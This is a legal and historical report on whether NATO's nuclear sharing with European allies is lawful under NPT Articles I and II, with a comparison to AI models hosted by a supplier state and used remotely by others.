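# NATO nuclear sharing as a precedent for AI models hosted in another state

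## The treaty articles and the two kinds of sharing

Nuclear sharing is an arrangement in which a state without nuclear weapons stores another state's nuclear weapons, trains with them, plans for their use, or may deliver them in war. The best-known case is in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance of European and North American states. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and NATO policy allows allied personnel to use American bombs in a war. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood 2025), a study of whether the practice is lawful, dates sharing of this general sort to 1954. Its legality is in doubt because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, forbids the United States to transfer nuclear weapons,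 or control over them, to anyone. The United States holds that no transfer takes place until a decision to go to war, at which point the treaty would no longer apply.

Something similar now happens with artificial intelligence. A few companies train the most capable models and keep them on their own servers, while governments and firms in other countries use them over a network without holding a copy. Whether the nuclear case is a useful guide to the AI case depends on what the treaty forbids and on what exactly the user of a remote model receives.

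### Two classes of states

The NPT consists of a preamble and eleven articles, printed in full in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The treaty is built on two classes of state. Article IX, which also covers ratification, defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet this definition, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon State.

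Because the test is a cutoff date, a state that explodes a bomb later does not become a nuclear-weapon State under the treaty. Adding a state to the class would require an amendment, which any of the five existing nuclear-weapon States can veto under Article VIII.

*NATO and the Frameworks of Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament* (Caughley and Afina, 2020) puts the number of parties to the NPT at 191. These include the five nuclear-weapon States and 185 non-nuclear-weapon States. The remaining party is evidently North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Iranian members of parliament were debating an exit in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and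 exit from NPT* (2026).

Non-nuclear-weapon States agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but keep a right to civilian nuclear energy. The five nuclear-weapon States keep their weapons for now but promise, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

### What Articles I and II forbid

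Article I binds the five and Article II binds everyone else. The two are close to being mirror images, though not perfect ones.

| Matter | Article I (nuclear-weapon States) | Article II (non-nuclear-weapon States) |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons | Not to transfer them "to any recipient whatsoever" | Not to receive them "from any transferor whatsoever" |
| Control over them | Not to transfer it | Not to receive it |
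| The route | "directly, or indirectly" | "directly, or indirectly" |
| Making and acquiring | Not to "assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon State to make or acquire weapons, or to acquire control over them | Not to make or acquire weapons, and not to "seek or receive any assistance" in making them |

The ban on transferring nuclear weapons applies to "any recipient whatsoever". That includes a non-nuclear ally such as Belgium, an organisation such as NATO, a private group, and even another of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Read literally, the ban would prevent the United States from handing a warhead to Britain just as it would to Belgium.

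Article I lists control separately from the weapons themselves, so a state could break it by giving another state the power to decide over a weapon that stays where it is. This matters for AI, where the question of control arises because nothing moves.

The treaty does not explain "directly, or indirectly". The natural reading is that a nuclear-weapon State may not use a go-between, such as a third state or an alliance body, to do what it may not do itself.

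The clause on assistance, by contrast, prohibits only help to non-nuclear-weapon States, so the United States may help Britain design a warhead but may not help Germany do so. It covers a broad range of conduct, because the words "in any way" precede its three verbs and encouragement alone is enough to breach it. Article II is narrower. It forbids a state to seek help in manufacturing nuclear weapons but does not mention help in acquiring control of them.

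The articles do not define "transfer" or "control". They do not mention stationing (placing a weapon on an ally's territory while keeping custody of it), training an ally's pilots, or planning together. They also do not mention aircraft or missiles. The preamble refers to the means of delivering nuclear weapons, but only as something that a future disarmament treaty should eliminate.

### How lawyers read a treaty

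For gaps like these, international lawyers turn to the rules in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 31, an interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and any agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, and any practice in applying the treaty that establishes such an agreement. Article 32 lets the interpreter use drafts, negotiating records and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty, either to confirm a meaning or to settle it where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. The Convention is newer than the NPT and does not apply retroactively, but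 the same rules bind states as customary law, according to the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. The Commission's conclusions form the annex to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). They treat interpretation as a single combined operation, in which a lawyer considers these sources together instead of stopping at the first one that gives an answer.

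According to the Commission, later practice counts towards the meaning of a treaty under Article 31 only if it reflects a common understanding that the parties are aware of and accept. Silence can amount to acceptance, but only "when the circumstances call for some reaction". American bombs have been in Europe for decades, but that does not by itself prove that the NPT permits them. It also matters what the other parties knew and whether they objected.

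Hood applied the rules to the two undefined words, starting with their dictionary meanings. "Transfer" can mean to convey something "from one person, place or situation to another". In that sense stationing is a transfer, since the bomb has gone from American soil to, say, Italian soil. But it can also mean to make over "the possession or control of" a thing, and in that sense stationing is not a transfer as long as American troops keep custody. "Control" is also ambiguous. If it means exercising a "restraining or directing influence", an ally with a voice in nuclear planning arguably has some. If it means having power over the weapon, whether the ally has control depends on whether a share of that power is enough or the power must be complete.

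Two further arguments do not quite settle the question. The first is that Article I lists control separately, so "transfer" of a weapon should mean something that does not already involve control. Hood replies that the drafters may have wanted to cover two situations: a weapon moving together with control over it, and control passing while the weapon stays where it is. The second argument is that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons should be read strictly, given its purpose. States that share nuclear weapons answer that nothing has spread until possession or control changes hands, but that is the point in dispute. Hood concludes that the text alone leaves open whether stationing, training and joint planning are lawful. The wording supports that conclusion, although English definitions alone could not have settled the question, because the Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese texts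 are equally authentic.

### Weights, and models that stay at home

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and when a user types a question, the computer combines it with them to produce an answer. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

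Bengio and colleagues arrange the ways of releasing a model along a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. People can use the next group of models through an application, such as a chatbot on a phone, or through a programming interface, which lets a customer's own software send requests and receive answers. Some interfaces also let customers adjust the model for their own purposes. In all these cases, the supplier keeps the weights. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are further along the scale. At the far end, the developer also publishes the training data and code.

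For the comparison with nuclear weapons, the important distinction is between using a model through an interface and downloading its weights. A hosted model is one whose weights stay on servers that the supplier runs, and using it over a network is remote access. A ministry with remote access sends text to the model and gets text back. The supplier can correct the model for every user at once, refuse a request or close an account. A ministry that has downloaded the weights can run the model on its own machines, keep its data at home and remove the safeguards. The developer cannot recall those copies, whereas the owner of a bomb can take it home, as the United States did with the bombs it once kept in Greece.

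Some arrangements fall in between. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern AI, describes a US-led partnership of allied states and two ways members might use its models. Users could connect directly to a central service, or the partnership could move the model to a licensed body in a member state, which would then serve users there. The proposal uses "transfer" for the second option, in which the model itself changes hands. One author's word choice proves little about law, but it fits how people in the field tend to talk.

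A state that can download an open model for free may still want a closed one, because closed models are on average more capable and few governments could afford to train a rival. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent tests, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months. In cyber capabilities, the British government's AI institute found the best open models four to seven months behind, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A lag of that size is tolerable for most office work, but it could matter a lot to a national agency trying to find flaws in its software before an attacker does.

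### Suppliers, users and the question between them

Here, "supplier state" means the state whose weapons or AI models others use, and "user state" means the state that relies on them. "Host" would be ambiguous because it has been used for both sides. Caughley and Afina call the allies that store American bombs "host countries", so a host in their sense relies on another state's weapons. Bengio and colleagues use "hosts" for those who run closed models and can send out fixes to everybody, which makes the host the party that others rely on.

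The precedent fits AI less closely because the supplier of a model is normally a company rather than a state. But companies are subject to government orders. In June 2026 the American government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

If use without possession is not "transfer" for bombs, is it also not "transfer" for AI models? The NPT does not cover AI, so the question is how its terms would apply by analogy if states wrote a similar ban for models, or argued from the nuclear example without one. Scholars have begun to connect the two fields. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) urged nuclear disarmament scholars to pay attention to that summer's events in AI. However, few published works test the treaty's terms against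 hosted models, and the reasoning that follows is original to this report.

If "transfer" means moving a thing to another place, the supplier of a hosted model has a stronger case than the United States that it has transferred nothing, because the United States moved its bombs to Europe while the weights stay where they are. If "transfer" means handing over possession, neither has made a transfer, because the bombs are under American guard and the weights are on the supplier's servers.

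The comparison reverses for the term "control". A user state does not have sole power over a hosted model, since the supplier can cut off access. But if control requires only a directing influence, the user state has a great deal of it, because it runs the model and chooses its tasks every day. An ally's influence in a NATO planning meeting is less concrete. The American interpretation also relies on a delay, because the allies would receive the bombs for use only after a decision to go to war. Remote access to a model involves no such delay, since the user state already uses the model in peacetime.

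## American nuclear bombs at European air bases

The United States stores about 100 nuclear bombs at six air bases in five allied countries. All are B61-12s, which aircraft drop on their targets. Each has a yield of up to 50 kilotons, roughly three times that of the Hiroshima bomb. NATO governments do not publish the numbers, so outsiders rely on researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, who compare official documents, press reports and satellite images. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives their estimate of the total, and *Nuclear Notebook* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) gives their estimate for each base.

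| Base | Country | Bombs (estimate) | Aircraft that would carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s |
| Volkel | Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As |
| Büchel | Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados |
| Ghedi | Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados |
| Aviano | Italy | 20–30 | American F-16s |
| Incirlik | Turkey | 20–30 | American aircraft flown in during a crisis, or Turkish F-16s as a fallback |

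The two Italian bases differ in who would drop the bombs, which matters for the legal argument. At Aviano, American crews would drop American bombs from American aircraft, and Italy provides only the location. At Ghedi, Italian crews would drop the American bombs. The host country's crews would also do so at Kleine Brogel, Volkel and Büchel. Greece has a reserve squadron with a possible nuclear role but hosts no nuclear bombs.

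### Changes since 2025

In January 2025 the head of the American agency that builds nuclear warheads indicated that the B61-12 had fully replaced older versions of the bomb in Europe. Its guided tail makes it more accurate, but the ageing European F-16s and Tornados cannot use the guidance. The F-35A can, and every user state except Turkey is buying it. The Dutch air force switched its nuclear role to the F-35A in June 2024, and Kleine Brogel and Büchel are expected to receive their first ones in 2027. In October 2026 Germany still sent three Tornados to Aviano for Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear exercise, according to Lrytas' *NATO pradėjo kasmetines branduolines pratybas, kuriose dalyvauja 17 šalių pajėgos* (2026).

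Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy at least 12 F-35As and join the sharing arrangement. Starting in the mid-2030s, the jets will go to RAF Marham, an air base in eastern England that used to store American bombs. Kristensen and colleagues presume the jets will carry B61-12s, since Britain's own nuclear weapons are all on submarines. The NPT's ban on transfer would apply to Britain's case, but the clause on assistance would not, because Britain is a nuclear-weapon State.

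The US Air Force flies its own F-15Es and F-35As from RAF Lakenheath, about 30 kilometres from Marham. American nuclear bombs may already be there. In July 2025 an American C-17 transport plane landed at the base under unusual precautions. Observers quoted in Nukewatch UK's *How the US Air Force brought nuclear weapons to Lakenheath air base* saw crews unload it with lift trucks certified for nuclear weapons, while a no-fly zone covered the area. The analyst William Alberque treats the delivery as a fact in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*.

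Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists are less sure. Satellite images in their *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (2026), published in November, showed that builders were still extending a security fence from 10 aircraft shelters to 22, all with underground vaults. Delivering the bombs before finishing the fence would be odd but not impossible. The Defense Post noted that the British defence ministry neither confirms nor denies the presence of nuclear weapons anywhere. If the bombs did arrive, the European total is closer to 120 than 100.

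In June 2026, American officials were discussing nuclear deployments to additional allies, and Poland and the Baltic states had shown the most interest, according to *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026). The report relied on unnamed sources of the *Financial Times* and did not describe any agreement as imminent.

### From the vault to the aircraft

The United States owns the bombs, guards them and holds the codes that unlock them. At four of the six bases an ally would supply the aircraft and the crew. Both sides have a say in the decision to use a bomb, but their powers are unequal. Governments keep the detailed procedures secret, and the order of some steps is uncertain, but in a war the sequence would be roughly this:

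1. The bombs start in storage. Each lies in a vault under the floor of an aircraft shelter, and an elevator raises it when operators unlock the system. A vault can hold four bombs but probably holds one or two. At bases that an ally runs, an American unit called a Munitions Support Squadron controls and maintains them. Only American C-17s may fly them in or out.

2. The allies give political approval. NATO, in a factsheet of 2022, makes any nuclear mission of the alliance conditional on approval by its Nuclear Planning Group. This body dates from 1966 and consists of the defence ministers of every member except France, with NATO's Secretary General in the chair. A committee of officials called the High Level Group, which the United States always chairs, advises it, according to Forrester (2026), in *Strategic shift*.

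3. The American president authorises use. NATO also lists authorisation by the British prime minister, without explaining why an American bomb should need it.

4. Someone with the right code unlocks the bomb. The lock, a permissive action link, is a device that prevents anyone from arming the bomb without the code. The codes stay in American hands, according to New Kontinent.

5. Ground crews load the bomb onto the aircraft. At Aviano an American pilot takes it over, and at Volkel a Dutch one does.

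6. The aircraft takes off. An F-35A has a single seat, so a Dutch pilot would fly without an American on board.

Control could be said to pass in the fifth step, when an allied crew takes over an unlocked bomb. Until then the ally can refuse to take part but cannot use the bomb. Afterwards the pilot can refuse or use it. A commander might order the aircraft back by radio, but this would work only if the pilot obeyed. Colangelo (2025), in *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law*, asks whether this pilot has "ultimate control" over the bomb, even though the article concludes that nuclear sharing is lawful.

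NATO says the arrangement shares the mission and the political responsibility for it, but not the weapons. That fairly describes the first three steps, but it is hard to reconcile with an armed bomb under the wing of a Dutch or Belgian jet. The United States answers that the treaty no longer applies by that point.

### What a state can do to bombs on its own soil

Writers on nuclear sharing often call it a "dual-key" system. The lawyer Mika Hayashi, on whom Colangelo relies, uses the term figuratively. The American key is the power to use the bomb, and the ally's key is the power to veto any nuclear attack from its territory, even after Washington has decided on one. An ally that supplies the aircraft can also order its crews to stay on the ground.

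A veto looks like some degree of control, and Colangelo thinks it is. Defenders of sharing reply that the veto merely reflects a state's sovereignty over its own land. Colangelo finds this weak, because a state can sign away such rights by treaty, so an ally that still has the veto has it by arrangement. But the reply is better than Colangelo allows, at least for the veto over territory, because Article I forbids the *transfer* of control. Italy could refuse foreign military flights from its soil before any American bomb arrived, so the United States did not transfer that right to it.

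Turkey has used its position as a host more than the other allies have. It does not let the United States base fighter-bombers permanently at Incirlik, so in a crisis American aircraft would have to fly in to collect the bombs stored there, or the United States would have to ship the bombs elsewhere first. Both options need Turkish cooperation.

The attempted coup of July 2016 showed how exposed the guards could be. Incirlik lost power for nearly a week and American security forces went on full alert, according to CovertAction Magazine, a campaigning outlet relaying research by the Federation of American Scientists. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan accused the head of the US Central Command of taking sides. Three years later, after a clash with Turkey over Syria, American officials reviewed plans for an emergency evacuation of the bombs, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Kristensen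 and colleagues. The bombs apparently stayed, but their number has fallen from 90 in 2000 to between 20 and 30 now.

No public account suggests that anyone tried to seize a bomb in 2016. But the few American troops at an ally's base depend on the host government for electricity, roads and airspace. The host can isolate them, which would make the bombs hard to use or remove but would not let the host detonate them. A coded lock should stop a mutinous officer from detonating a stolen bomb the same night, but it would probably give less protection against a government with its own engineers and months to work on the bomb. American custody therefore depends partly on good relations with the host, a weakness that a supplier of AI models avoids by keeping the weights in its own country.

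### Stationing

Whether stationing breaks Article I depends first on what counts as a transfer. Hood reports that, for the NATO states, a transfer occurs only if the weapon is in another state and control over it has also passed. A bomb in an American vault in Belgium meets only the first condition. Critics can point out that Article I bans the transfer of weapons *or* of control over them, so physical movement alone should count.

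NATO has a better argument in the word "recipient". Article I forbids transferring nuclear weapons to a recipient, and Article II forbids receiving them from a transferor, which suggests that a transfer needs two parties. The dictionary sense of "transfer" as moving a thing from place to place fits this wording poorly, because a place is not a recipient. When American airmen fly a bomb to Aviano and other American airmen lock it in a vault, the United States is the only party. Italy has the bomb on its territory but has not received it in the way that a buyer receives goods.

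The critics' case is stronger at Ghedi, an Italian base where the United States stores bombs close to the Italian aircraft that would carry them and the Italian crews who train for the mission. Italy lacks only the order and the code. A critic could call this an indirect transfer, which the treaty also forbids, or the first stage of a transfer that is completed when an Italian pilot takes control of a bomb. NATO replies that Italy does not control the bombs, because nobody there can use them without the order and the code.

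Both sides also appeal to the treaty's purpose. The preamble cites the UN General Assembly's calls for an agreement to prevent the "wider dissemination" of nuclear weapons. Critics can argue that bombs in five more countries are more widely disseminated than bombs in New Mexico, where the largest American store is. NATO measures the spread by the number of states that possess or control nuclear weapons, and stationing does not change that number. These arguments leave the question open for bases like Ghedi, as Hood found. NATO's argument is somewhat stronger at Aviano, where no Italian would carry the bombs, because of the treaty's wording about recipients.

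### Training

Allied forces practise for nuclear missions in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. The 2026 exercise began in Italy on 13 October with forces from 17 countries and no live weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO launches nuclear deterrence drill as tensions rise globally* (2026). One aim is to practise moving bombs safely from the underground vaults to the aircraft (Σταύρου, *Steadfast Noon 2026*, 2026). Many of the countries contribute only conventional support. In 2025, for example, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden sent fighter jets to support the aircraft with the nuclear role.

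NATO has a simple legal case for drills that use dummy bombs. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans the transfer of nuclear weapons, and these drills transfer none. In answers to its allies in April 1967, which Colangelo reprints, the United States interpreted the article as covering only bombs and warheads, not aircraft or other means of delivery. It would be strange if the treaty let the United States sell Belgium an aircraft that can carry a nuclear bomb but forbade training Belgians to fly it.

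The question would be harder if the training used live weapons. Hood suggests that giving allied personnel access to real bombs in training might count as conveying them from one person to another. If "transfer" means handing over possession or control, the answer would depend on what the trainees may do with the bomb. An airman who loads a live bomb without supervision arguably possesses it for a few minutes, while one who watches an American open a vault does not. NATO's assurance about live weapons covers the annual exercise, but the public knows little about routine training at the bases.

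Critics have another argument, which does not depend on the word "transfer". Article I also forbids a nuclear-weapon State to assist a non-nuclear-weapon State "in any way" to acquire control over nuclear weapons. The training prepares Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian crews to take over American bombs in a war. If the takeover would give their states control, the training looks like assistance in acquiring it, even if the crews train only with dummy bombs. Only the United States would be in breach, since Article II is narrower on this point.

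NATO can reply that a pilot who drops one bomb on an American president's order has not acquired control for Belgium, because the decision was never Belgium's to make. Or it can rely on the American position that the treaty no longer applies once there is a decision to go to war, in which case the crews are training for something lawful. Hood rejects that position and holds that a wartime handover would break the treaty, yet counts training among the practices that the treaty leaves undecided. These two conclusions are consistent only if preparing for a forbidden handover is not itself assistance. A treaty could make that distinction, but the words "in any way" make it hard to read into this one.

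The treaty's purpose does little to settle whether training is allowed either. Training adds to the number of people who could carry out a nuclear attack, which critics see as the kind of readiness that non-nuclear-weapon States gave up. NATO's view is that skill without a bomb is not proliferation. Many air forces could learn to drop a nuclear bomb, and the treaty focuses on keeping the bomb away from them.

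### Joint planning

The Nuclear Planning Group gives allies a say in nuclear planning without moving any weapons. The dictionary definition of "control" doesn't settle whether that say amounts to control. Hood notes, against the critics, that each ally is only one voice among many and may well lose the argument.

NATO's wording partly supports its critics. In its 2022 factsheet, NATO says the bombs remain under American "custody and control", but it also credits the Nuclear Planning Group with "political control over all aspects of NATO's nuclear mission". NATO can distinguish control over a mission from control over a weapon, but that distinction is weak when the mission is to drop the weapon.

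The rules on approval matter more than the vocabulary, because advice alone would be hard to call control. NATO says that a nuclear mission can go ahead only with the group's approval, and NATO bodies decide by consensus. On paper, then, a single ally can block a mission, which is more power than Hood's one voice among many. Critics can fairly call this a restraining power that the allies have because the United States agreed to it. Italy's right to close its own airspace, by contrast, needed no American consent.

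An ally can block a NATO mission, but the president commands American forces outside NATO and could order an attack with American bombers or submarines. The allies also cannot make the president use a bomb, even if they act together. For NATO, control over a weapon has to include the ability to fire it, and consultation in the Nuclear Planning Group does not give Belgium that ability. The ability to obstruct is not enough, since a neutral country that closes its airspace to a bomber does not control the bombs on board.

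That objection weakens the broadest definition of control but does not show that control requires the power to act alone. In ordinary English, two officers share control of a missile if both must agree before it can be launched. The more binding the approval rule would be in a war, the more an ally resembles one of those officers rather than the neutral country, but no one outside the governments concerned can be sure how binding it would be.

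The argument from purpose favours NATO more here than on stationing or training. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone uses a nuclear weapon may make its use less likely, and gives none of them a weapon it could use alone. Critics answer that the treaty divides states into those that may have a part in nuclear weapons and those that may not, and that regular planning of nuclear strikes gives Belgium or Germany a part the treaty forbids them. Hood leaves the issue open because a treaty against proliferation could aim to stop any sharing of control, or only the handover of complete control, and the text does not specify which.

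## How the words of Articles I and II were negotiated

The double meanings of "transfer" and "control" predate the treaty. In 1961 the UN General Assembly approved an Irish resolution that asked nuclear states to refrain from "relinquishing control of nuclear weapons". The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it but read it differently, according to Lambert's official history, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*. The Americans thought such an agreement would allow both their bombs on allied soil and a new nuclear fleet run jointly by NATO members. The Soviet government insisted that any agreement stop the fleet. That dispute held up the treaty until late 1966.

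### The multilateral force

The United States proposed the fleet, known as the multilateral force, at a NATO meeting in December 1960. The first version had five American submarines with Polaris nuclear missiles, but in 1963 President Kennedy switched to surface ships. The participating countries would own the force jointly, sailors from several of them would crew each ship, and NATO's supreme commander in Europe, always an American, would command it. According to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, a chapter from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, coded locks would reserve the decision to fire for the American president. Washington hoped a share in the fleet would satisfy West Germany's wish for a say over nuclear weapons and keep it from building its own.

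In April 1963 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that West Germany would begin by pressing NATO to replace unanimity with majority voting, which would end the American veto. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017), the fullest account of the American-Soviet talks, reports this prediction. The mixed crews did not reassure the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, either. He argued that Germans on a ship with nuclear missiles would have access to them, whoever else was on board.

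NATO's existing arrangements worried the Soviet leaders less. In October 1963 Nikita Khrushchev told his allies that he would not oppose them as long as a treaty restrained West Germany. Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected strongly and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral nuclear forces by name. A few weeks later Gromyko told Kennedy that the Soviet Union would sign a treaty if the United States dropped its plan for the fleet.

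The fleet also met resistance in the West. France opposed it, the American defence department thought it redundant, and Britain proposed a different force built around its own bombers and submarines. President Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964, but officials in his State Department kept promoting the idea, so Moscow could not be sure that it had been abandoned. Meanwhile Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, offered the allies a committee for nuclear consultation, which grew into the Nuclear Planning Group. American officials called the fleet "hardware" and the committee "software". The Soviet Union at first denounced the committee too.

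### Three positions in Geneva

The main forum for negotiating the treaty was the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. Its members were five NATO states, five states of the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet-led alliance) and eight non-aligned states, although France never took its seat. The American and Soviet delegates co-chaired it. Hood finds three positions among the members on what Articles I and II should forbid.

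The NATO states wanted a narrow ban. The British delegate defined proliferation as a state or group of states gaining "its own independent capability to fire nuclear weapons". The American draft of August 1965 took a similar approach, banning the transfer of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state and any other step that would raise the number of states and organisations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". This would allow a jointly owned fleet as long as the American president could veto a launch. It might also allow a European force that took over all of Britain's weapons, even without an American veto, because the force would replace Britain as an independent nuclear power and leave the total unchanged.

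The Soviet draft of September 1965 went much further. It barred non-nuclear states from having "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. It also barred nuclear states from handing the weapons, or control over their "emplacement and use", to soldiers of a non-nuclear state, even soldiers under an alliance's command. This would have ruled out the fleet and, on a natural reading, the wartime role of allied pilots. But the draft did not ban stationing, and Hood finds that the Soviet proposals left room for it if a nuclear power kept command of the weapons. Moscow had a practical reason to allow stationing because, as Selezneva points out, it kept many nuclear weapons on its own allies' territory.

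The non-aligned states and some of the Soviet Union's allies wanted to block every way nuclear weapons could reach non-nuclear countries. Burma asked for "watertight" non-proliferation. Latin American states proposed to ban the "receipt, storage, installation, deployment" of nuclear weapons in any non-nuclear country. Poland went beyond the Soviet position and wanted to forbid moving the weapons into another country even if their ownership, possession and control did not change. India objected to the special treatment of allies, saying "There cannot be three categories of nations", by which it meant nuclear states, their allies and everyone else.

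In November 1965 the General Assembly, by 93 votes to none, told the committee to write a treaty "void of any loop-holes", but its resolution did not define a loophole. The United States and the Soviet Union both voted for the resolution and later quoted it against each other.

In October 1965, before the General Assembly voted, Spurgeon Keeny of the US National Security Council read the Soviet draft as a ban on what NATO was already doing. He guessed that Moscow might give up that language if Washington gave up the fleet. Later that month Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked Dobrynin whether the draft was aimed at NATO's existing arrangements, and Dobrynin answered only that it was aimed at proliferation.

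### Which words went and which stayed

By April 1966 the committee was stuck, and the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the articles privately. In June, Dobrynin told William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, that NATO's present arrangements did not concern Moscow. The decisive meetings took place in New York in September, and both governments kept records of them.

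At the first meeting, on 22 September, Gromyko asked whether the fleet was still planned. He also said that by "indirectly", a word the final treaty uses without defining, he meant the transfer of weapons through an alliance. The Soviet Union would be satisfied, he said, if the plans had been abandoned and the treaty banned both direct and indirect transfer. Rusk complained that too much "theology" had built up around particular words. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1966), Gromyko replied that a general promise would let each side interpret its own acts as it liked, and that such a treaty would be "stillborn".

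Two days later the ministers had three versions of Article I in front of them. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that evening shows how they differed:

- The first banned transfer "through" military alliances. The negotiators had struck out "access" and "right to fire", and had added "control over" at the Soviet side's suggestion.
- The second, a Soviet text, banned transfer *to* alliances as well.
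- The third named no recipient and used the words "to any recipient whatsoever".

The difference between "through" and "to" was serious. Weapons go "through" an alliance if it merely passes them on to West Germany, and "to" an alliance if it owns them. Gromyko feared that alliance ownership would give non-nuclear members access to the weapons without any weapon coming under national control. He moved three teacups around the table to explain the point.

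Foster did not dispute the substance of the Soviet text, which prohibited only what American law already prohibited. But writing the prohibition into the treaty would have meant publicly abandoning the fleet at West Germany's expense. According to the Soviet record, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), he compared this to rubbing salt in a wound. He argued that a word such as "whomsoever" could cover alliances without mentioning them. Gromyko was unconvinced, and complained that "any recipient whatsoever" seemed to forbid a state to transfer weapons to itself and that the proposed language was open to a "50-50 interpretation".

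Selezneva credits Gromyko with proposing the phrase "to any recipient whatsoever", but in both governments' records of 24 September, Foster argued for the general wording and Gromyko resisted it. The idea was American, though Gromyko may have put the phrase forward himself later in the autumn.

In the last days of September, a joint working group drafted a version that banned transfer to a non-nuclear state "individually or collectively with other members of a military alliance". Selezneva reports that State Department officials who dealt with Germany, or who wanted to keep some form of multilateral force possible, would not accept that wording. The general phrase replaced it, and by December the two governments had agreed on both articles.

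| Wording | Whose proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "National control", "independent power to use" | American | Dropped |
| "Participate in" ownership, control or use | Soviet | Dropped |
| "Access" to the weapons | Soviet | Dropped |
| "Emplacement" | Soviet | Dropped |
| "Information or documentation" on using the weapons | Soviet | Dropped |
| "Control over" the weapons | Soviet | Kept |
| Transfer "through" alliances | American | Replaced by "to any recipient whatsoever" |
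| Transfer "to" alliances | Soviet | Replaced by "to any recipient whatsoever" |

The Soviet side gave up every word that would clearly have covered allied planning, training or the wartime handover, while the United States gave up its narrow test of independent power to fire, and with it the jointly owned fleet. The West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, had told Johnson on 26 September that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer.

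The American concession was limited. Rusk assured Johnson in October that the text would still allow a multilateral body to which non-nuclear allies contributed, provided that it did not own the warheads, and that existing arrangements would not be disturbed. In November two government lawyers also concluded that NATO's bilateral arrangements would not be disturbed (Fisher and Meeker, 1966, *Revised Draft Language for a Non-Proliferation Treaty*). Johnson reportedly thought the chance that the Soviets would accept was less than one in a hundred.

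For AI, the most interesting discarded word is "access". A ministry that uses a hosted model has access to it without possessing it. A ban on access would plainly have covered this arrangement, but a ban on transfer may not.

### What Moscow agreed to

Alberque, who worked on arms control at NATO when he wrote his study, argues that the two powers deliberately drafted the articles to be compatible with NATO's arrangements. Selezneva calls the outcome "an agreement to disagree", a phrase she takes from the historian David Gill. She says Moscow accepted the weaker arrangements in practice for the sake of the treaty, but still believed they violated at least its spirit.

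Both accounts say the United States gave up the proposed NATO nuclear fleet in exchange for keeping the existing nuclear-sharing arrangements. They disagree about whether the Soviet Union accepted the American reading of the text or only stopped objecting to it.

Alberque's best evidence is that Soviet diplomats had explicit language against participation and access and dropped it, even though they knew what NATO was doing. Gromyko also told Rusk that he was not asking for the treaty to ban consultation among allies, because it should list only what was forbidden. In January 1967, Foster told West German officials that the Soviets had agreed that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, including training on aircraft and missiles without real warheads.

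The evidence gives that last step only limited support. A rule that everything not prohibited is permitted cannot settle a dispute over what the prohibition covers. The deletion of "emplacement" is also weaker evidence than it seems. Alberque counts it as a Soviet concession on stationing, but in the 1965 drafts the word concerned a non-nuclear state's share in deciding where weapons would go, and Moscow had not been trying to ban stationing as such.

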